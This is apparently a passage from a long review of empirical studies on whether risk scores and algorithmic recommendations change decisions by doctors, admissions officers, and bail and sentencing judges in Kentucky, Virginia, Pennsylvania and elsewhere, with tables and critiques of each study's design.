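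So a bare number can change what professionals do in real cases, although the number may not have been the only cause. The doctors who saw it also attended teaching sessions about the formula and the drugs, and after a year they received feedback on how many of their patients had felt sick.

Kappen and colleagues could not determine why the extra treatment failed to reduce nausea. The predictions may have been too inaccurate, the drugs may have worked less well than expected, or doctors may still have given too few drugs to the patients most at risk. Many of the doctors the team interviewed and surveyed found a bare probability hard to use. Kappen, Van Loon and colleagues (2016) report that doctors made decisions about nausea mostly by intuition and did not see it as one of the most important outcomes, and that the formula did not weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. The team concluded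 that adding recommendations to the predictions would be an important step.

Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, studied 1,483 patients who stayed in hospital after surgery. They compared a period of usual care with a later period in which the screen showed both the risk and a recommended treatment, based largely on international guidelines.

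| | Risk only | Risk with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Randomly assigned doctors | The same department before and after |
| Preventive treatment, compared with usual care | About twice as much | 0.5 more drugs per higher-risk patient |
| Odds of nausea or vomiting, compared with usual care | 0.97 times as high | 0.60 times as high |
| Margin of error for the odds | 0.87 to 1.10 | 0.43 to 0.83 |

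If 43% of patients would otherwise have felt sick, multiplying the odds by 0.60 would reduce that to about 31%. Among high-risk patients, the odds fell further, to 0.45 times what they were before.

The later study is weaker evidence for recommendations than a randomized trial would be, because it compared results before and after the change. Any other change at the hospital between those periods could have produced the improvement. In the first study, both groups of doctors worked during the same months, so any such change affected both. Kappen and colleagues point out that 34 of the 42 attending doctors in the later study had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results, which might have led them to prescribe more even without the recommendations.

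The team still thinks the recommendations were probably the cause, since prescribing and nausea both changed most for the patients at highest risk. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because doctors who had just learned that their high-risk patients were still being sick might have treated those patients more on their own initiative.

Both studies used usual care as the baseline, so neither directly compared a bare risk with a recommendation. Comparing the two formats means comparing studies with different designs, done at different times and on somewhat different patients. The recommendation also gave doctors useful information about how much treatment a given risk called for, so it did more than present 77% in a different way.

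Even so, the pattern fits Adam's experiment, in which clinicians followed instructions more than flags. It is relevant to any court that attaches a default decision to a score, as Kentucky did for bail. The benefits are harder to generalize to courts, because unnecessary detention does a great deal of harm. An unnecessary anti-nausea drug usually does little harm, so a recommendation that leads doctors to prescribe freely can be good even if the prediction behind it is mediocre.

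### Two scores for the same applicant

Imai's and Kappen's teams varied whether decision-makers saw a score or a recommendation. Testing whether the score itself affects decisions would require showing them different scores for otherwise similar people, and deliberately giving real people worse scores would be unethical.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). They worked with a highly selective American university that had stopped requiring standardized tests and wanted another signal to help its admissions officers. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from past decisions, one trained on a single year's applications and the other on two years'. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on one set of applications and 0.87 and 0.88 on another, so neither was clearly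 the better choice.

However, the two models often rated individuals differently. Each placed applicants in a decile from 1 to 10, and the deciles differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly picked which model's decile the officers would see, so an applicant with a 5 from one model and an 8 from the other was equally likely to be shown as either. The officers did not know which model had produced the decile.

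Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted 4.4% of those shown with their higher score and 4.0% of those shown with their lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on admissions.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The margin of error runs from about 0.2 percentage points lower to 1.1 points higher. Only 4% of applicants get in, so an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment rules out officers simply following the score, but the score could still influence them enough to matter to an applicant.

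If officers were relying on the score, a bigger gap between the two scores should have made a bigger difference to admissions. Lee and colleagues found no such pattern, although their breakdown appears to contain an error. Where the first model's score was three deciles higher, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants shown with that score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower one. The breakdown lists this as a negative effect of the higher score instead of a positive one, and the other rows for that model are also reversed. With the signs corrected, applicants with gaps of two or three deciles seem to have done somewhat better when officers saw the higher score, but those with a gap of five deciles did worse, so there is still no steady trend.

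Lee and colleagues also observe that admission rates rose with the displayed score, and infer that the scores were "consequential inputs". This doesn't follow, for the same reason as in Dane County. The models were trained to reproduce the university's past decisions, so admission rates would rise with the score even if no officer had seen it.

The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it in a general way while ignoring modest differences, such as between a 6 and a 7. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The second would matter more for other institutions, because officers who use a score loosely might still respond to a much higher or lower one.

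The way the university presented the scores may have contributed to the result. It described them as a rough signal for deciding which applications to read early or look at again, attached no recommendation, and used no cut-off. The officers were also experienced and had essays and recommendation letters to draw on. All of this should reduce reliance on the scores, but every officer worked under the same conditions, so nobody knows how much the description mattered. The university could have tested this by telling some officers, chosen at random, that the scores were a rough signal and telling the others that they were a validated prediction.

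## Studies of court records when scores or recommendations were introduced

Most courts start using a risk score or a recommendation without running a randomized trial. Researchers can still use court records to estimate the effect if they find similar cases that the change did not affect. Economists have done this for bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia. These studies cover real decisions by many judges, but the courts did not assign the scores or recommendations at random, so each finding depends on assumptions about what would have happened without them.

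### Kentucky: a recommendation added to an existing score

Kentucky's judges already had access to risk scores when the state began recommending how to act on them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this sequence to separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the scores.

Pretrial officers, who are court employees, scored each defendant using the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a set of twelve yes-or-no questions. Scores of 0 to 5 points were labeled "low" risk, 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high". Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, an officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offense. The officer could mention the risk category but did not give the points. The judge then decided on bail within a few minutes, without the defendant present and before any prosecutor had reviewed the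 charges.

On June 8, 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, a decision that Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

In Kentucky, Mr Pruitt would have got 7 points for his pending charge, 2 for the missed hearing and 2 for the earlier misdemeanor. His total of 11 is "moderate", so the judge would have heard a recommendation to release him without requiring money. But if the officer could verify neither his address (2 points) nor his means of support (1 point), he would have had 14 points, a "high" label and no recommendation. Verifying an address meant reaching at least five people through the defendant's phone, so his recommendation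 could have depended on whether enough people answered.

The law recommended lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up about 90% of the total, but judges had been granting it in only 32% of all cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have applied only to scores below 4, rather than to all scores below 14.

### Comparing 13 points with 14

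Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the law took effect, using about 131,000 cases. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, in low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise in high-risk cases. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. They followed the same trend before the law, but her data cover less than three months of that period because Kentucky had changed its scoring that March.

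Albright then looked at cases close to the line between "moderate" and "high". Someone with 13 points is nearly as risky as someone with 14, so a sudden jump in leniency between them must come from something else that changes at the line. After June 2011, the defendant's category went from "moderate" to "high" at the line, the recommendation disappeared, and the share of defendants with a felony conviction happened to rise from about 40% to 60%. The category change and the difference in felony convictions predated the law, so she subtracted the jump in leniency that had existed before it to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

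| Cut-off | What differs across it | Jump in lenient bail before the law | Jump after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 points | "Low" or "moderate" | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 13 or 14 points | "Moderate" or "high", felony record and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

Among defendants with 14 points, 16% got lenient bail, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%. This method assumes that the category and the felony record each had the same effect before and after the law.

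That assumption could fail because the law also required judges to consider the category, which had been optional. If some judges had not been hearing it, part of the 6.2 points could be the effect of the word "high". Albright checked this at the lower cut-off, where people on either side had the same recommendation, so any change in the jump should reflect how often judges heard the category. Dividing 7.9 by 9.9 gives 0.80, so she infers that judges had consulted the category in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or a 30% to 40% increase in lenient bail.

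This range understates the uncertainty. It allows for not knowing how strongly judges reacted to the word "high", but not for the margins of error in the jumps themselves, and the jumps before the law come from very little data. The range also depends heavily on the 80% figure. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that Kentucky's tools were available before the law but "not consistently used". If judges had consulted the category in only half of cases, the range calculated the same way would include the possibility that the recommendation had no effect.

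Albright's better evidence comes from people charged with misdemeanors who scored zero points. The judge hardly needed the word "low" to see that someone with no record and a minor charge was low risk, so hearing it more often should have made little difference. The share of these people given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's March 2024 draft gave a higher figure for marginal cases, a 50% increase. McKay (2025) repeated it in *Who decides?*, a magazine article based on a September 2024 draft. Albright's April 2025 version gives 50% only as the unadjusted result for low- and moderate-risk cases in general.

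The jump at the lower cut-off is also evidence from real cases that a risk category affects what judges do, which hypothetical cases could only suggest. After the law, defendants just inside the "low" category were 9.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just outside it, although their scores and recommendations were almost the same. This doesn't show that words influence judges more than numbers, since Kentucky's judges heard only the words. Albright treats the whole jump as the effect of the category, which would be wrong if something else changed at that cut-off, as felony records did at the other.

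Immigration detention provides further evidence that recommendations matter. Albright cites research by Hausman, who found that release rates fell by half after the US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so he could not separate the two effects. In the Dane County trial, by contrast, a report with a recommendation hardly changed bail. Kentucky's results could differ from Dane County's because a law backed Kentucky's recommendation, because the recommendation reached judges in every eligible case, or because those judges had only a short phone call on which to base their decisions.

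### What a mistake costs the judge

Albright argues that the recommendations in Kentucky's law did more than convey information about risk, because judges could already learn the risk category and the law would otherwise have changed nothing. She proposes that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for mistakes. People can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can tell when a detained defendant would have behaved well. If the judge followed the legislature's recommendation to release the defendant, some of the blame for the crime goes to the legislature.

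In a simplified version of the model, a judge releases someone if:

chance of misconduct × cost of a mistake < cost of detention

Suppose the judge puts a defendant's chance of misconduct at 0.2, and that, in arbitrary units, a visible mistake would do 10 units of damage to her reputation and detention would do 1.5. The expected damage from releasing him is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so she detains him. If a recommendation to release reduces the damage from a mistake to 7, the expected damage from release falls to 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, and she releases him even though her prediction is still 0.2.

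Before the recommendation, she would release anybody whose risk was below 15% (1.5 ÷ 10), and afterwards anybody below about 21% (1.5 ÷ 7). The recommendation therefore changes her decision only for people whose risk she puts between 15% and about 21%. In Albright's full model, the judge chooses whether to require money for release, which leads to detention only if the defendant can't pay. The 1.5 could then represent a 50% chance of a detention that she weighs at 3.

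A recommendation to detain should have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignores it and turns out to be wrong has no excuse. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics said, among other things, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Some judges have themselves described using recommendations or scores as cover.

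### Cover or scientific authority?

Under the scientific-authority hypothesis, a judge follows a tool because she believes it. In the example, a recommendation might persuade her that the defendant is less dangerous than she thought, so that she lowers her estimate from 0.2 to 0.14. The decision would be the same:

| | Chance of misconduct | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of release | Decision |
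|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 | Detain |
| Recommendation gives cover | 0.20 | 7 | 1.4 | Release |
| Recommendation changes her belief | 0.14 | 10 | 1.4 | Release |

A court record would show only that a judge released a defendant, not whether she trusted the risk score or followed it to avoid blame. Her reason matters to anyone trying to change how judges use scores. Telling a judge about a tool's low AUC might make her trust it less, but if she wants to avoid blame, she has reason to keep following it even when she thinks the prediction is poor.

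The results for defendants with no points fit the cover explanation better. Judges presumably knew that these people were low-risk, so they hardly needed a scientific authority to persuade them. But the evidence does not establish cover as the reason either. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from a law and they thought they ought to, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason. Some may have required money out of habit until the law made them think about it.

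A recommendation can also give a judge information about risk beyond the category. "Moderate" has no fixed probability, as Albright points out, so a judge might have taken it to mean a 40% risk. The judge could then have lowered that estimate on learning that the state recommended release for moderate-risk people. Albright's test assumes that judges who knew the category could learn nothing more about risk from the recommendation, which may not be true.

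Better data could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could ask judges to estimate each defendant's risk before and after hearing a recommendation. The estimates should change if judges defer to the recommendation's authority, but not if they only use it as cover from criticism. Researchers could also vary who else learns of the recommendation, because one that the public can't find out about could still persuade a judge but wouldn't give her cover. They could also compare judges who are close to re-election with judges whose jobs are secure, because those with more to lose should value cover more.

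Albright also cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which examined cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were wrongly high or low still affected the sentences judges gave. Guidelines are not risk scores, but this is evidence from real courts that an official recommendation can influence a judge even when it is a mistake. A judge who didn't notice the error might have followed the recommendation because they trusted it, or because they would follow a recommendation regardless of its quality.

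### The effect in Kentucky wore off

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) covers the same law over a longer period than Albright's data, which end in June 2013. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of that gain was gone by the start of 2016. She told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

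The effect on who was in jail was smaller from the start. Stevenson and Doleac report that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, while following every recommendation would have raised it by 37 points. Within a couple of years the rate was lower than before the law. The small rise probably means that many of the people judges newly released without money bail would have paid bail and left jail anyway. A 30% to 40% increase in lenient bail for marginal cases therefore does not mean that the number of people going home rose by that much.

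Some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge granted it to 37%, departing from the recommendation in nearly two-thirds of cases. Albright's 2024 draft reported that this variation widened racial gaps. The draft found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded to it less. The 2025 version does not include this result.

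The reason the effect faded is unclear. Judges may have stopped expecting the legislature to take the blame, or stopped paying attention to a recommendation they heard every day. Kentucky also replaced its tool with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so part of the later decline could be a response to different scores. A study that covered only the first year would have greatly overstated the law's lasting effect.

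Stevenson and Doleac think that politics explains much of the resistance. They argue that voters punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but rarely notice an unnecessary detention. They contrast Kentucky, where judges are elected, with New Jersey, where the governor appoints them. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after a reform that included a risk tool, but the reform also made many other changes, so the contrast is only suggestive.

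### Virginia: scores that moved sentences but not the total

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing statewide in 2002. It covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who would otherwise have faced jail or prison under the state's guidelines. The legislature wanted to identify the lowest-risk 25% so that judges could divert them, usually to probation or another sentence in the community.

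Doleac (2019) reported in a seminar abstract that people who scored just above the "low-risk" cut-off were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people who scored just below it. The two groups were nearly identical, as in Kentucky, so the difference can be attributed to the cut-off. But the "low-risk" label and the recommendation for diversion began at the same score, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them judges responded to.

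The overall rates hardly changed, with diversion going from 34% to 33% of eligible offenders and incarceration from 81% to 82%. These results are compatible because judges can treat low scorers more leniently and high scorers more harshly without changing the totals. Judges again varied widely, with the strictest diverting about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool, but that it did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims other than preventing crime. The clearest example is in the working paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), which found that judges tended to be lenient towards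 young defendants despite their high scores. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Judges' leniency towards young offenders fits poorly with the idea that scores have an authority of their own. Youth raises the score on most tools, but many judges think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Such a judge can believe the score completely and still reject the recommendation, so her override is not evidence that she distrusts the tool. The override isn't necessarily a mistake either, because a sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk.

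### When overrides make things worse

Mistakes are easier to identify in bail decisions, because the law usually restricts judges to predicting whether someone will miss court or be arrested. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Release rates fell sharply where the recommendation switched to detention, so judges were responding to the tool, but they also often overrode it.

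Angelova and colleagues asked whether the overrides made decisions more accurate. A judge might override the tool just because she wants to release more people than it recommends, which reflects different values rather than an error. They therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared how many of those 80 missed court or were arrested with what the number would have been if she had released the 80 with the lowest scores.

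Some of the people with the lowest scores were in jail, where they could neither miss court nor be arrested in the city, so how they would have behaved if released was unknown. To estimate this, the researchers relied on cases having reached judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release many of the kinds of people whom strict judges detain, so their cases provide some of the missing outcomes. The researchers then extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if everybody below a given score were released. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

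The researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and that nearly 70% did no better than random choice. On average, overriding raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more people for every 1,000 released. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, so the judges were not simply focusing on the most serious outcome.

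Most of these judges, then, relied on the tool too little. By following it more closely, they could have had fewer missed hearings and arrests without detaining more people. If calling the tool "validated" had persuaded them to do that, the label would have helped, even if the evidence didn't fully support it. This depends on the tool being reasonably good. The city had developed its tool on local defendants and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated algorithm did. Relying more on a tool like Colorado's CPAT, which had an AUC of 0.54 for new arrests, might not have helped at all.

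The other 10% of judges beat the tool, so deferring to it more would have made their decisions worse. They were as experienced as their colleagues and released people at similar rates, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts that the tool did not have. In the researchers' survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and its estimates depend on the trend across judges holding for people whom nearly every judge detains.

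One of its findings also fits Albright's model. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to detain people who were clearly low-risk. Angelova and colleagues regard this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that public attention may have made mistakes more damaging to the judges themselves. The two explanations imply different remedies, since reminding judges of the true base rate could correct an overreaction but would not reduce their fear of bad publicity.

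### What court records leave out

Albright's records contain the charges, the score and the bail decision, but not what the officer and the judge said to each other, so she had to infer from a ratio how often judges consulted the category. She also listened to eight sample calls from 2019 on the state's website. The calls included the defendant's name and age, information about the risk score, the charges and a description of the incident, but so few calls, made years later, are weak evidence of what judges heard in 2011.

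Court records also don't show why a judge overrode a tool's recommendation. The judge may have thought the tool was unreliable, trusted it but wanted less risk, learned something about the defendant, or ignored the tool, and the file would contain the same entry in each case. Records of judges agreeing with the tool are just as ambiguous.

These studies also cannot test the effect of a name or the word "validated", because every judge in the court system used the same tool under the same name. Kentucky's switch to the Public Safety Assessment changed the tool's name but also its formula.

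Kentucky's records might still allow a cleaner test of whether the names of the risk categories influence judges. When the state revised its scoring on March 18, 2011, it kept the tool's name and the words "low", "moderate" and "high" but raised the points for a pending case from 5 to 7. A defendant with a pending case and no other risk factor was therefore "low" on March 17 and "moderate" the next day. There was no recommendation on either date, so a drop in lenient bail for these defendants would be good evidence that judges were responding to the category's name. Albright's analysis starts on March 18, so it doesn't include this comparison.

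## Interviews and surveys of judges and other users

Some researchers have asked judges directly why they followed or ignored a score, because court records don't show this. The answers are good evidence of what professionals think about the tools they see at work, but weaker evidence of how much a score changes their decisions.

### "A statistically validated risk assessment"

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023. They came from four large urban courts in different parts of the United States and made up 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. Each court used a different tool. Esthappan also interviewed lawyers and pretrial officers, and spent 50 hours observing hearings in the Midwestern court.

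A typical hearing took about five minutes, and until it began the judge had only the police's account of the arrest. Many judges therefore valued having a quick score that came from neither side. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he turned straight to the number when he had not had time to read a file. Judge Williams doubted her court's scores, partly because some of the information came from defendants themselves, but she still found very high and very low scores useful.

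The judges also had to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions they could, and they tended to accept a score when it matched their own view of the case. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal record. In another case, which Esthappan observed, Garcia interrupted a public defender who was citing a low score and ordered the defendant detained, because the charge involved a high-capacity gun magazine. Judge Miller came closest to deferring to science, saying that a tool based on so much data would be "more accurate than your gut", though this advice applied to defendants whom a judge already planned to release.

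Judges worried about publicity too. Judges in one court had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making decisions that would appear in it the next day. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. This directly supports Albright's idea that judges use tools as cover. Assessors may do the same. In their review *Risk Assessments for Violence and Reoffending*, Viljoen and Vincent (2020) quote one who said that risk tools "back you up if something goes wrong".

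Most of the hearings that Esthappan observed began with the judge announcing, "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." The judge is addressing the defendant, the lawyers and the public, who might later criticize her, and she can say this whether or not she believes in the tool. The word "validated" could therefore affect decisions even if it doesn't persuade any judge that the score is right, because a tool that nobody had validated would give her less protection from criticism. Esthappan did not interview defendants or members of the public, so it is unknown whether the announcement impresses them.

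Esthappan concludes that judges selectively cited scores to justify punitive decisions. The interviews are stronger evidence that judges used scores selectively than that they did so to be punitive. Judge Hall used a score to resist a victim's demand for jail, and Judge Garcia ignored a high score to be lenient. Esthappan acknowledges that the study doesn't measure how these practices affect who goes to jail.

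Judges in the Southern court were more skeptical of scores than judges elsewhere, and they hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores. This resembles the result of the experiment on trust seals, in which a seal raised trust only among people who trusted the institution behind it. Just eight of the judges worked in the Southern court, so the pattern is only suggestive.

### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

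Official backing was not enough to make judges defer to Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. The legislature required the state's sentencing commission to create it. Its development took a decade and included several public hearings, according to *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed its accuracy and fairness before courts began using it in July 2020.

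For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges from five counties about a recidivism risk assessment instrument and found that almost all of them ignored it. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected what they did. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless".

The tool adds up points for facts such as age, sex and past convictions, and classifies the total, from 0 to 18, as low, typical or high risk. After years of public criticism, the commission stopped showing judges the score. They see only a small box on the sentencing form, which contains "Additional Information" if the person's risk is low or high and "NA" if it is typical. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence report, which describes the person's background. The commission hoped these reports would help judges find people who could safely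 avoid prison.

Most judges found the suggestion unhelpful and ignored it, because they had settled habits about when to order a report and did not want to change them. Nearly half found the reports themselves unhelpful, often because they could get the same information by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to keep people in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

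Many judges also knew little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form its recommendation appeared, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether the county used it. The commission had promised six months of training, but its staff told Pruss the pandemic had disrupted their information campaign.

Distrust was usually a secondary reason. About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and others objected to racial bias or thought experienced judges did not need the tool. But most of them wanted more data at sentencing, and some liked other risk tools. One judge who worried about racial bias still said, "I'm a believer in science", and therefore thought judges should use risk assessment.

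These interviews show that judges may pay no attention to a tool despite a legal mandate and an outside review. They are a poor test of whether scientific labels persuade judges, because many of these judges had never noticed the tool's output, and it contained no prediction for them to believe. Counties where presentence reports include a more detailed risk assessment provide a better test. Some judges there were enthusiastic about that tool, but judges told Pruss that even these reports never "dramatically changed" their minds about a sentence.

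The commission chose the neutral words "Additional Information" for the box, but one judge was concerned about the name of the tool itself. Because people know the words come from "the risk tool", they could still make a judge wonder whether the defendant was dangerous. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but if it does, it would mislead judges about low-risk defendants, who get the same two words as high-risk ones.

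Pruss approached 86 judges, and 17% took part. Some of those who declined said they knew too little about the tool, so judges in general were probably even less familiar with it than those she interviewed. Pruss, who discloses that she regularly contributes to campaigns against prison technology, concludes that states should abandon risk tools because they cost a lot and achieve little. Her interviews are good evidence against Pennsylvania's tool, but weaker evidence about tools that show judges a category or recommend a sentence, such as Virginia's, which did change individual sentences.

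### Foot-dragging and gaming

In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin (2017) compares how criminal courts and online newsrooms use algorithms. According to Stanford News (2017), she had been studying three American courts and one French court since 2015, and had interviewed judges, defense attorneys and probation officers. In both settings, managers often described their organizations as "data-driven", while staff limited the algorithms' effect on their work by dragging their feet, openly criticizing the tools or gaming them. Christin calls this gap between intended and actual effects "decoupling".

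According to Esthappan's summary of this research, judges in one Southern court thought that risk scores existed to monitor them and would make their skills less important, so they effectively ignored the scores. A professional with that fear might resist a tool more strongly if it were known for scientific accuracy, because it would be a more credible replacement, so a label like "validated" could reduce reliance on it.

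It is unclear how common this fear is. Pruss heard it in some interviews, including from a judge who said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", but most of the judges she interviewed followed Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion. Viljoen and Vincent cite a youth justice survey in which only 22% of judges and 36% of probation officers thought that risk tools made staff more accountable.

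Esthappan notes that court officers sometimes adjust a tool's inputs to get a result closer to their own view. This gaming makes court records harder to interpret. In Kentucky, for example, an officer who wanted Mr Pruitt released might have tried harder to verify his details, which could have kept him out of the "high" category. If the judge then released him, the judge would appear in the records to have followed the tool, even though the officer's opinion had shaped its result.

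### What judges want

Surveys are less detailed than interviews but reach more judges. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) asked why judges in Virginia used the state's sentencing tool so differently. In the winter of 2017–18, they mailed an anonymous survey to all 161 of the state's Circuit Court judges, and 85 (53%) replied.

In a survey, about eight in ten judges thought that sentences for drug and property offenses should take account of the risk that the offender would commit another crime, and as many said they were familiar with the risk assessment tool. About half said they relied equally on the tool and on their experience as judges, and a third relied mainly on experience. One judge paid "very little attention" to the risk worksheets and said, "I also don't go to psychics." The researchers also interviewed 24 judges, and *Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues,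 2019) reports that some of them did not know what the tool was for or what evidence supported it. Training probably didn't explain much about the science, because new judges got only two slides on the tool.

Many judges wanted better sentencing options more than a better tool. *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* (2018), another account of the survey, reports that a strong majority considered the local alternatives to imprisonment "inadequate at best". Three-quarters said having more of them would change how they sentenced. One judge wrote that people referred for mental health treatment waited thirteen weeks for a first interview. Sentencing data support these complaints, since Garrett and Monahan found that judges imposed more alternatives to jail in districts with more treatment services. A judge can therefore believe a "low risk" result and still choose jail because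 there is nowhere else to send the person.

The survey also asked about requiring judges to write down a reason whenever they denied a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. Six in ten respondents thought this would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed the requirement, and some complained about the extra paperwork.

Garrett and Monahan also describe a survey by Chanenson and Hyatt of 137 judges in 37 states. The great majority supported using risk assessment at sentencing in some way, but many thought their own judgment was more accurate. The judges were more comfortable using it to release low-risk people than to imprison high-risk ones. Chanenson and Hyatt warned that their sample was small and unrepresentative.

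In DeMichele and colleagues' national survey on pretrial decisions, which Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% decided in line with the recommendations more often than they agreed with the scores. Some of them may have wanted protection from blame, but others may have reached the same decisions for their own reasons.

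More than half of the judges in Pruss's study wanted something other than what Pennsylvania's tool provided. One asked for the words "high, moderate, or low", and another said, "Show me the math". Some wanted to know how different sentences affect reoffending. An ordinary risk score can't be used for this because it predicts whether a person will reoffend without estimating how a particular sentence would change that.

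### Clinicians and very ill patients

Clinicians' trust in a system can depend on the patient as well as on the system. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care units. They asked whether the clinicians would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient:

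| Patient | Trusted the AI | Strongly distrusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on an ordinary ward | 75% | 2% |
| Getting worse, on an ordinary ward | 47% | 7% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% | 12% |
| In the emergency department, with no clear diagnosis | 44% | Not reported |

Trust was therefore lowest for the patients whom a good prediction might help most. That may be sensible, because mistakes do more harm to very ill patients and predictions may be less accurate for them. If trust depends this much on how ill the patient is, a general claim that a system is "validated" may reassure a nurse on an ordinary ward more than a doctor in intensive care.

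Darla and colleagues also showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts. Ten preferred alerts that let them opt in to the AI's suggestion, and seven preferred recommendations linked to evidence. Eight preferred an alert that did not openly mention increased acceptance of AI, so appealing to popularity may not persuade clinicians. But some pairs differed in several ways, and everyone saw them in the same order, so it isn't clear which differences mattered.

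The survey has other limits. The researchers advertised it through email lists, flyers and word of mouth, so they could not calculate a response rate. Only 22 of the 57 clinicians had used AI in their clinical work. The survey also recorded only what the clinicians said about trust, not whether they followed any advice.

### When what people say differs from what they do

People don't always know what influenced them. In the MedAssist survey, physicians reported less influence than their decisions showed. People can also see a fault more easily in others. Nine of Pruss's 15 judges volunteered that judges dislike being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them.

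Judges also have reasons to misreport how much they rely on risk scores. In Wisconsin, *Loomis* bars judges from using a COMPAS score to determine the length of a sentence, so a judge who admits to doing so may face an appeal. A judge who wants to deflect blame for a controversial release has a reason to overstate her reliance, and could do so in open court while understating it to a researcher.

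The best check is to compare what judges say with what they do in the same place or the same experiment:

| Judges | What they said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About half always or almost always considered the tool, and a third usually did | Gave alternative sentences to 42% of low-risk and 23% of higher-risk offenders |
| University of Alabama experiment | Predictions, descriptions and management plans were equally valuable as evidence | Ruled more strictly after reading predictions |
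| Pennsylvania | Almost all ignored the tool | Did not change how often they ordered reports |

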